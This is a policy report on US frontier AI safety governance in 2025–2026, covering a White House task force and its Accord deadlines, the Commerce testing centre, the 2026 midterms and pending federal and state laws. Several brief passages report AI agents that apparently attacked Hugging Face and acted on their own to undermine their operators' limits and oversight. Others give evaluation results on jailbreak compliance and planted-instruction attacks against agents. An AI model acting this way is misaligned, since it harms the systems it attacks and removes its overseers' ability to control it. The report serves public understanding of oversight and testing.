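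If the task force asks, federal prosecutors are supposed to notify it when they open an AI investigation and before they bring charges. The law firm Bracewell expects this to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case.

### The milestones of 3 December

Clayton's group met the six signatories again on 3 December and set dates for the first time, according to CNA (2026). SpaceX attended as the owner of xAI.

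| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor alignment and keep models out of systems they should not enter |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

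The promises are easier to check because they have dates, such as the December 31 deadline for having an auditor. But the auditors will start a month before companies have to have the minimum standards in place, so they may have little to measure the controls against at first. The White House did not announce any penalty for missing a date or any plan to publish the auditors' findings.

The statement also covered cryptography, where AI companies had recently made discoveries that worried security experts. Officials and companies repeated the government's view that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*, the NSA, CISA and Cairncross's office had already issued a joint statement on the subject, and companies including Amazon, Apple and Google joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers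 can't break. The agencies that already had the expertise and authority did most of the visible work on this problem.

### More attention, or a substitute for rules?

Several Democrats suspected that the task force was mainly for show. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Josh Gottheimer, who later co-wrote the bill for compulsory NSA reviews, questioned whether the task force would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia welcomed Clayton's appointment because AI needed sustained attention from senior officials. But he complained in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, "We still do not know what authority this new role will have". He also did not know whether Clayton would set safety standards or review advanced models.

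Clayton replied to this kind of criticism on 17 October. He said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and to require developers to deal with any harm they caused. In his view, a company whose product hacks a website is responsible even if the agent acted on its own. He cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. Kupor had been just as firm five days earlier. He said the government would verify companies' claims and was not "just going to sit around and wait", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But he opposed a general slowdown because other countries would carry on.

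Police officers enforce existing laws, but Clayton's task force has no regulatory power of its own, and its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Kupor pointed to product liability and other existing law, which gives companies a reason to be careful. But courts can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes that the Accord is meant to prevent.

Still, this was more than public relations. In early 2025 the administration had no policy on loss of control, but by the end of 2026 the director of national intelligence was negotiating deadlines for controls on what models do during training. The administration chose to study a risk that its own June order had left out.

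The critics are right, however, that the Accord contains no binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for such rules in September but got promises that they could have made to each other without the government. As long as the Accord appears to be working, Trump can use it to argue against any stronger measure that Congress proposes.

Incident reporting is the best test of Clayton's intentions. It would place little burden on developers, the charter raises the possibility of making it compulsory, and the events of the summer showed why the government can't rely on companies to volunteer everything. If he recommends a legal duty to report incidents in February and Trump supports it in Congress, the Accord will look like a first step. Otherwise the next president will inherit the companies' own auditors and board committees, which the companies can dismiss at any time.

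## The government's testing centre under Trump, 2025 to 2026

The companies that signed the Accord had until the end of 2026 to hire outside auditors. The government already had its own evaluators in a small Commerce Department office, which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute. Trump's officials kept the office, gave it more to do and renamed it twice. But its regular budget stayed at $10 million a year, and after July 2026 it had no permanent director.

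### A new name and a changed mission

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the first renaming on 3 June 2025 and promised that the centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI. According to the department's statement, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the centre would also investigate "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems" and represent the US abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* adds that the centre would check foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to take control).

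The office had met its foreign counterparts in San Francisco seven months earlier to work together on testing, but part of its job was now to resist other governments' rules. Lutnick was also asking its staff to both judge and promote American models, which gave them a reason to be lenient about the models' flaws.

The centre's daily work changed less than its mission. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its primary role appeared "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate models and act as the industry's main contact in government. Before the renaming, staff had been told to give priority to reducing ideological bias in the systems they evaluated, according to a Wired report cited in Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. By comparison, Lutnick's list of cyber, biological and chemical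 risks was a return to the centre's original work.

The second renaming came with Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on the term "Super Intelligence". NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term in a version edited the next day.

### Five developers and a missing announcement

The centre kept its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but renegotiated both to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and xAI was the most surprising addition. Fortune reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had all signed up in 2024 to help the institute write its guidelines, but Elon Musk's companies had not.

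Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the announcement of the three new agreements from its website. White House officials had asked for this while they finished the June order on testing, according to the Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. The agreements apparently remained in force.

The centre also made agreements with organisations that don't build frontier models. NIST lists one with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and another with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. Under the second, the centre helps evaluate models that agencies might use through a shared platform called USAi. This may give the centre's findings more influence, because a federal buyer can decline to use a model that tests badly, even though developers don't have to act on the findings.

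### What the centre found in Chinese models

The institute's two published tests under Biden were of American models. The best-known ones under Trump were of Chinese models.

In autumn 2025 the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). DeepSeek's models were behind in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. One American model did similar work for about a third less on average, which was unexpected because DeepSeek was famous for being cheap.

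The security results bear most directly on severe harm. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow instructions an attacker had planted to divert them from their task. The centre also tested for censorship, which matters to buyers but has little to do with weapons or hacking.

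The centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. That put it roughly level with the best American models of August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. It was still the most capable Chinese model the centre had assessed, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes.

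An eight-month lead is comfortable commercially but leaves little time to prepare for a dangerous model. DeepSeek's models are open, and if the gap stayed the same, an open Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, by about February 2027, without the filters the Commerce Department had insisted on. The estimate is rough because the centre averaged many abilities, and a model can be further behind in hacking than in mathematics. The centre also compared only publicly released models, which excluded Mythos, so the true American lead in April was probably longer.

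### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk a few weeks before, and some officials thought that dispute was the reason for his removal.

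The government could have kept Burns as director but out of decisions about Anthropic. There is a reasonable argument for not letting a developer's former employees judge its models, but the government didn't apply that rule to others. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety that July. Removing Burns also meant that the centre lost a director with inside knowledge of Anthropic in the month the company announced Mythos.

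Chris Fall replaced him within about a week. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and in June he led talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. His office seems to have tested the model days before the government blocked it.

A Commerce spokesperson confirmed Chris Fall's resignation on 20 July, the day OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. An official said that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). That is hard to reconcile with the department's April announcement, which praised the "scientific leadership" Fall would bring and presented him as the person to keep America ahead in evaluating models. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and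 was already assessing candidates for the permanent job. He was still acting head in November, when ABC News published the Associated Press report on the centre's troubles.

### The assessments that stopped appearing

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who halted publication of the centre's assessments in June. The halt was meant to be temporary, but in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

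Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August. That month five Democratic senators also asked the administration to explain how it decided to restrict access to models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They called the process "ad hoc and unpredictable" and wanted a public framework in law.

Secrecy can keep useful details from attackers, but a government can publish results without publishing its method, as Britain's institute did with Mythos in April. Secrecy also doesn't seem to have applied equally to every country's models, since the centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was published.

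Some officials instead thought Cairncross wanted more control over evaluations, the Journal reported. They complained that the June order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A national security memorandum published around the same time named security officials in its section on AI threats and left out the centre.

OpenAI lobbied for the centre. In a June policy paper, it called for the centre to get more money and responsibilities, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, praised the staff's technical skill. The company had a commercial interest in supporting the centre, because a familiar civilian office with no power to block a release is easier to deal with than an intelligence agency. Still, the praise suggests that the centre's work is useful to developers, who would otherwise have little reason to praise it.

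### Money and staff, compared with Britain

| Year | Money | Staff | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million in the March appropriations act | Five senior appointments in April | Elizabeth Kelly, from February |
| 2025 | A year-long stopgap law broadly repeated 2024 spending | Most staff still on probation in February | Kelly, until February |
| 2026 | About $15 million: $10 million appropriated and $5 million from a loan | Less than a third of the British institute's | Burns, for four days in April; Fall, from April to July; Raman, acting, from July |

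*Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) lists the five appointments of 2024, which included Christiano and officials for strategy, operations and international work. The $10 million loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to agencies' computer systems. The centre is spreading the loan over two years, so a third of its money in 2026 was borrowed. Congress appropriated no more than in 2024, although models had become far more capable and the centre was working with five developers instead of two.

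Estimates of the gap with Britain's AI Security Institute differ. The Associated Press put the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer put it at almost six times. The loan explains the difference:

- Without the loan: $10 million × 8 = $80 million
- With the loan: $15 million × 6 = $90 million

Since Transformer's figure was "almost" six, both estimates put the British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

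Transformer also found that, in documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, the companies credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. This suggests that the American centre found less, but developers choose what to include, and American testers may have reported some findings only through classified channels. In September 2025 OpenAI did credit the centre with discovering two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within a working day.

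More money would have to come from Congress. The House bill to write the centre into law would authorise $20 million a year, the most that the chamber's rules allowed. That is about a quarter of the budget of the centre's British counterpart. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. Some members have considered moving it to the Energy Department, because Commerce's aim of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. Authorising money only sets a limit, and appropriators decide how much the centre receives.

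### What the centre still produced

In October 2026 the centre, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents misbehave during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov, they apply when an agent, without being instructed to, undermines its operator's limits or human oversight. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Under them, a developer should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

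The guidance dealt with loss of control, the risk missing from Lutnick's 2025 list, and with the kind of failure that had led to the attack on Hugging Face three months earlier. NIST also presented it as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation about incident response. NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May, before the summer's incidents. The guidance only asked companies to notify the government, while Jay Clayton's task force was considering compulsory reporting.

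The centre's other main product that month was DualChem, a chemistry benchmark made with Scale AI. Its 600 questions are realistic and ambiguous, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could lead to either a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas older tests mostly used obviously harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they typically answered half the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

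More worryingly, models often disagreed with experts on how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they recognised that the information could be misused. The researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These results don't show that a novice could make a chemical weapon with a model's help, because answering questions is only a small part of that work.

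DualChem also shows how slowly the centre can build tests with so few people. Scale and the institute announced their partnership in February 2025, and this first benchmark took 20 months. They keep the questions secret, so outsiders have to trust the people who made the test. That is harder because Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, and Michael Kratsios, who now helps to oversee the centre, was an executive at Scale between his two periods in government.

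Agents are harder to test than models that answer questions. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test them, even for an agent that books flights. Checking that the agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake it made along the way. In July, NIST opened a broader testing platform that grades models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Secret data alone won't solve the problem Kapoor describes.

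### Closer to the White House

Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with his department around April 2026, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report in The Information. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, described the arrangement as an informal request to report to a White House office.

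A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The centre had little say in June's block on Fable 5, which supports that view. Britain's institute also shows that testers can benefit from being close to power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute appears to have more influence across government than the American centre.

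Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating safety as a national security matter invites secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asked what role would be left for government testing if companies hired their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can dismiss an evaluator it hires or limit what the evaluator sees, as the Associated Press pointed out, but it cannot dismiss a federal office.

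The White House can, though, and it had already removed one director after four days. No evidence has emerged that officials altered a finding. But Cairncross took part in halting the centre's assessments about two months after Lutnick invited him to help manage it, so the critics have some grounds for worry. The comparison with Britain is also limited, because Leung's institute publishes many of its results. If the American centre's staff warned the White House about a model and officials ignored them, the public might never find out.

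## The 2026 midterms, Congress and the voters

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress meets in January 2027 and will sit for Trump's last two years in office. Many of the winners had campaigned against the AI industry, so more hearings and bills are almost certain. It is less clear that voters wanted action on frontier AI safety. Trump can also veto any bill Congress passes.

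### How much AI mattered in the election

In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a "major" factor, but reports differ on what the issue was. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* says the question was about data centres, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it was about AI and data centres together. If the poll did combine them, a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of rogue AI would have given the same answer.

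The sample was probably very large, because television networks have long shared exit polls and ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) shows about 79,500 respondents nationally. However, each question in such polls usually goes to only some of the respondents.

Many voters said AI was important to them, but few chose it as their most important issue. The Cato Institute (2026) cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1 per cent named AI and data centres as the most important issue, and a Gallup poll in which they ranked tenth of 11. The institute favours light regulation and may want to play the issue down, but AI also ranked low in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), where 44 per cent of registered voters said it was very important to their vote, placing it eleventh of 16 issues. CBS News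 (2026) concluded from its exit poll that the election was a referendum on Trump, and that the cost of living, tariffs, immigration and the war in Iran all hurt his party.

AI is nonetheless unpopular. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said it would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. That may be a little high, since the Cato Institute gives figures of 55 to 58 per cent for Ohio, Texas and Mississippi. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 per cent of adults called AI bad for society (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

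### Data centres, jobs and billionaires

The clearest votes against the industry were local. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, more than half of them in Ohio, although trackers count the measures differently. Some measures were outright bans, while others only required a public vote or a review before construction.

These votes are weak evidence of how voters view frontier risk. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 per cent opposed having a data centre in their community. When opponents explained their reasons in their own words, the environment came up in 28 per cent of answers, quality of life in 15 per cent and utility bills in 10 per cent. Only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry, and some of those people may have been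 thinking of jobs or privacy.

Candidates also campaigned against the industry's political spending. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Elon Musk spent about $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. Jobs were another worry, and 65 per cent of respondents in the ABC poll saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many of them.

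Data centres may symbolise all of this to voters because they are the only part of the AI industry most people can see. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings represent a fear of being replaced. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose a local data centre, while those who expect it to help are more open to one. But a politician could satisfy many of these voters without doing anything about frontier risk.

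When pollsters ask about severe risks, voters do say they are worried. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, including majorities in both parties, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others. Yet most also thought the US had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted AI development to stop completely.

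People who are concerned about AI do not always demand new laws. Boston 25 News reported in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* that about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living. A member of Congress who ignored frontier safety for two years would probably lose few votes over it unless there was a serious accident.

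### Is opinion dividing by party?

The best recent figures by party come from the ABC poll of 2,545 adults, the Pew survey of registered voters, and an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

| View | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 9–13 October | 80% | 54% | 26 |
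| AI is developing too fast | 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI is very important to my vote | Published 8 October | 54% | 34% | 20 |
| AI is bad for society | 9–13 October | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk of human extinction | 9–13 October | 40% | 24% | 16 |

The third row compares people who supported each party's candidates, and the others compare people who identify with each party.

Democrats are more worried on every question, but a majority of Republicans also want more regulation. The parties are much further apart on other subjects, such as the importance of climate and environmental policy, where the Pew survey found a 51-point gap.

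The gap between the parties also depends on the issue the question raises. It was 30 points when the ABC poll asked about economic inequality, which the parties have long disputed. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Republicans put more weight than Democrats on growth and competition with China. A bill to keep AI under control should therefore have a better chance with Republican voters than one that also deals with inequality. Dean Ball made a similar argument in 2024.

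There is less evidence about change over time, because few pollsters have repeated the same question. In Pew's earlier surveys, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about AI in daily life in 2021, and the parties were about level by 2025. Fox News reported in December 2025 that 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Worry rose 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents. If Democrats and Republicans each made up about 43 per cent of the sample, and independents the other 14, the rise among Republicans was roughly

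(7 − 0.43 × 10 − 0.14 × 11) ÷ 0.43 ≈ 3 points

That would mean the parties had moved 7 points apart. With about 430 people from each party in a sample of 1,001, a shift of that size could easily be chance. Still, it matches the direction of the change in Pew's surveys and of the gaps in autumn 2026.

Trump may be widening the gap himself. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In the ABC poll, 80 per cent of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49 per cent of other Republicans. So the next Republican leader could probably move many of the party's voters in either direction on AI.

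Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In April, about as many adults trusted Democrats more on the issue as trusted Republicans more. In October, 26 per cent trusted Democrats more and 19 per cent trusted Republicans more, but about half trusted neither. The gap between the parties was only two points in the AP-NORC poll two weeks earlier.

### What the AI industry's money bought

Two networks of political action committees fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Public First, backed by Anthropic, supports stricter rules. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

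| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races uncalled |

These are NDTV Profit's figures from the days after the election. One of the two races then uncalled was in Mississippi, where Leading the Future had backed the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith. She seems to have lost, because Republicans had 44 Senate seats before that race was called and still had 44 on 1 December.

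The win rates can't be compared directly, because the networks chose different kinds of races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to a WIRED report cited by Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Many of its candidates had little record on AI. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who have an even chance. Without influencing a single voter, it should expect

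40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42 winners

A network that backed 17 candidates with even chances should expect eight or nine to win. The real records are close to these numbers, so the money may have made little difference to who won. The chances are invented to illustrate how easily a network can improve its record by choosing safe seats.

The totals also combine Democrats and Republicans in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. The totals also leave out money spent against candidates, which paid for Leading the Future's best-known success. In June it spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier safety law, in a Democratic primary for the House. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, nearly a quarter of its total.

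That success was limited, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. It also led to protests by OpenAI's employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million to the network. In the autumn, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

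The networks may matter more for whom they helped send to Congress than for how often their candidates won. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier safety law, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help. Both have argued with companies over the details of AI legislation. Leading the Future can be less sure of its candidates' support. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after the election. The network also spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

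### The frontier bills

Every bill that the old Congress has not passed dies when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Returning members can reintroduce the same text, but several have reasons to change it first.

The FRONTIER Act is the bill furthest along. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and spent November reworking it. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to report more safety incidents, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

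The possible deals depend on how the dispute over state laws is resolved. Developers would accept some federal duties in return for a single national rulebook, and many Republicans want that rulebook more than they want the duties. A law that overrides only weaker state rules would let states go further, so companies would gain much less from it. Trahan's version would suit Democrats better but give Republican senators and Trump less reason to accept it.

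| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, reworked | Trahan (D); Obernolte (R) undecided | Incident reports, audits of AI-assisted development, a federal minimum |
| NSA review | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Government access to covered frontier models before release becomes compulsory |
| Testing centre | House Science Committee | Write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year |
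| Energy Department testing | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Developers must submit advanced models before deployment |
| Anthropic's draft | No sponsor announced | The government could block a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe |

Members of both parties wrote three of these proposals together, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has a separate bill on evaluating AI for nuclear risks. That is unusual for a subject on which the White House has a strong position. The sponsors disagree, however, about who should do the testing. Three departments could get the job, and each has committees in Congress that would like to oversee the testing.

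The annual defence bill is the outgoing Congress's last good chance to act. Its main AI dispute is over China's access to advanced chips. In November, members were trying to add parts of four export bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese customers use them remotely. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions.

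The hawks had lost a similar fight a year earlier, but a scandal strengthened their case. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after the disclosure of his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its directors. Records released in November showed that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. If passed, the restrictions would not require American developers to test or report anything.

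### A new caucus and a contested committee

In November more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its leaders are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. They plan to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened.

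A caucus is an informal group of members. It can't issue subpoenas, hold official hearings or send a bill to the floor, so companies would answer its questions after an incident only if they wanted to. It would be useful because members of both parties would hear the same account of an incident before their leaders told them what position to take.

A select committee could do more. Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, refused in October to rule one out. Some incoming committee chairs then lobbied against it to protect their jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee, but he lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not stated a position.

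The chairs are defending their power, but they also have a reasonable argument. Existing committees can write laws and already know the agencies involved, whereas select committees, like the House one on China, often can only investigate and recommend. Still, the China committee has staff who work on nothing else, and it has kept China in the news for years. The case for a similar committee on AI is strongest if the existing committees spend their time on data centres and chatbots. It is weaker if Trahan's bill is ready to advance, because a new committee would give opponents another reason to delay it.

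### What a majority can do while Trump has a veto

Democrats can investigate without Trump's agreement. They and outside groups have proposed investigating how AI companies disclose safety incidents, among other topics. In August, five Democratic senators could only ask the administration to explain its decisions on access to models. From January, committees with Democratic chairs can subpoena documents and witnesses.

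Subpoenas will probably work better on companies than on the White House. Companies cannot invoke executive privilege (a president's claim to keep internal advice secret), and they have to worry about their reputations. A committee could demand the audit reports that companies commission under the Accord but have not promised to publish. If officials refused to hand over the White House's testing framework, Congress might have to sue, and such cases can outlast a two-year Congress.

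Budgets offer a second route. Trump would find it hard to veto a bill that keeps the government open just to block an extra $10 million for the testing centre. But he would still have to sign it, and his officials would choose the centre's staff and could spend the money slowly. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) points out that a Senate majority can also refuse to confirm his nominees. The centre's director doesn't need confirmation, but the commerce secretary and the director of NIST do, so senators could ask nominees for those posts for commitments about the centre before voting on them.

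Binding duties on developers are much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If every member votes and no Democrat defects, the party needs:

- 60 − 56 = 4 Republican senators to pass an ordinary bill
- 67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators to override a veto
- 290 − 259 = 31 Republican representatives to override a veto

Four Republican senators' votes could be won, since Hawley, for one, has sponsored a tougher bill than most Democrats have. Winning eleven would be difficult, because those senators would have to vote against a president of their own party. Congress overrode only one of Trump's vetoes in his first term, on the defence bill that contained the National AI Initiative Act.

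NDTV Profit quotes Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, making the same point about 60 votes. The 60-vote threshold helps his network because it only has to stop or weaken bills, which takes fewer allies than passing them.

Trump might not veto every AI safety bill. Jay Clayton's task force is considering compulsory incident reporting, and if its February report recommends this, a narrow reporting law could pass with Trump's support. Democrats would then have to decide whether to accept that law or wait for a president who would sign a broader one. Waiting would be risky because they could lose the Senate or the presidential election in 2028.

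### State laws that stay in force

California, New York and Illinois all have frontier safety laws, which do not depend on who is president. California's took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

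These laws affect people and companies well beyond the three states. A developer can't sensibly run one safety programme for California and another for Texas. Once it publishes its safety plan for California, federal officials and voters elsewhere can read it too. The Cato Institute objects that one state's law could in this way become "de facto federal regulation".

The complaint is partly fair, because people in other states can't vote for the California legislators who wrote the rules. State laws with different deadlines and definitions also create work for developers that doesn't improve safety. But each new state law adds to that work, which gives developers more reason to ask Congress for a single federal standard.

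More states may follow. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills over the last two sessions, although most had nothing to do with frontier models.

The state laws also have limits. They mostly require companies to disclose what they do, and California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company with billions in revenue. No state has the NSA's classified knowledge of cyberattacks. The Justice Department can also challenge the laws in court under Trump's December 2025 order.

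A president who wanted to remove the state laws entirely would need Congress. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a moratorium, and a Democratic Congress is even less likely to pass one before January 2029. So unless the courts strike the laws down, developers will probably already be filing incident reports in California and New York when the next president takes office.

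## What to expect from the administration that takes office in January 2029

Federal attention to frontier AI safety barely existed in 2022, grew under Biden, shrank within weeks of Trump's return, and later recovered in a narrower form. The table compares the six measures in the month after ChatGPT's release, on Biden's last full day in office, three months into Trump's second term, and at the end of 2026.

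| Measure | December 2022 | 19 January 2025 | April 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential orders on severe risks | None | Biden's 2023 order and 2024 memorandum | No order; the memorandum under review | Order 14409, on hacking only; a task force studying wider risks |
| Testing centre | None | Up to $10 million; a director | Same money; no director | $10 million plus part of a loan; an acting director |
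| Access before release | None | Two developers | The same two | Five developers, plus a voluntary NSA review |
| Published evaluations and guidance | None | Two joint tests with Britain | Little change | Tests of Chinese models and advice on agents; most assessments withheld |
| Binding federal duties | None | Reports on the largest training runs | None | None, though Commerce used export controls against two models |
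| Congress | Almost no activity | Two committee bills had just lapsed | No law | Several bipartisan bills and a new caucus; no law |

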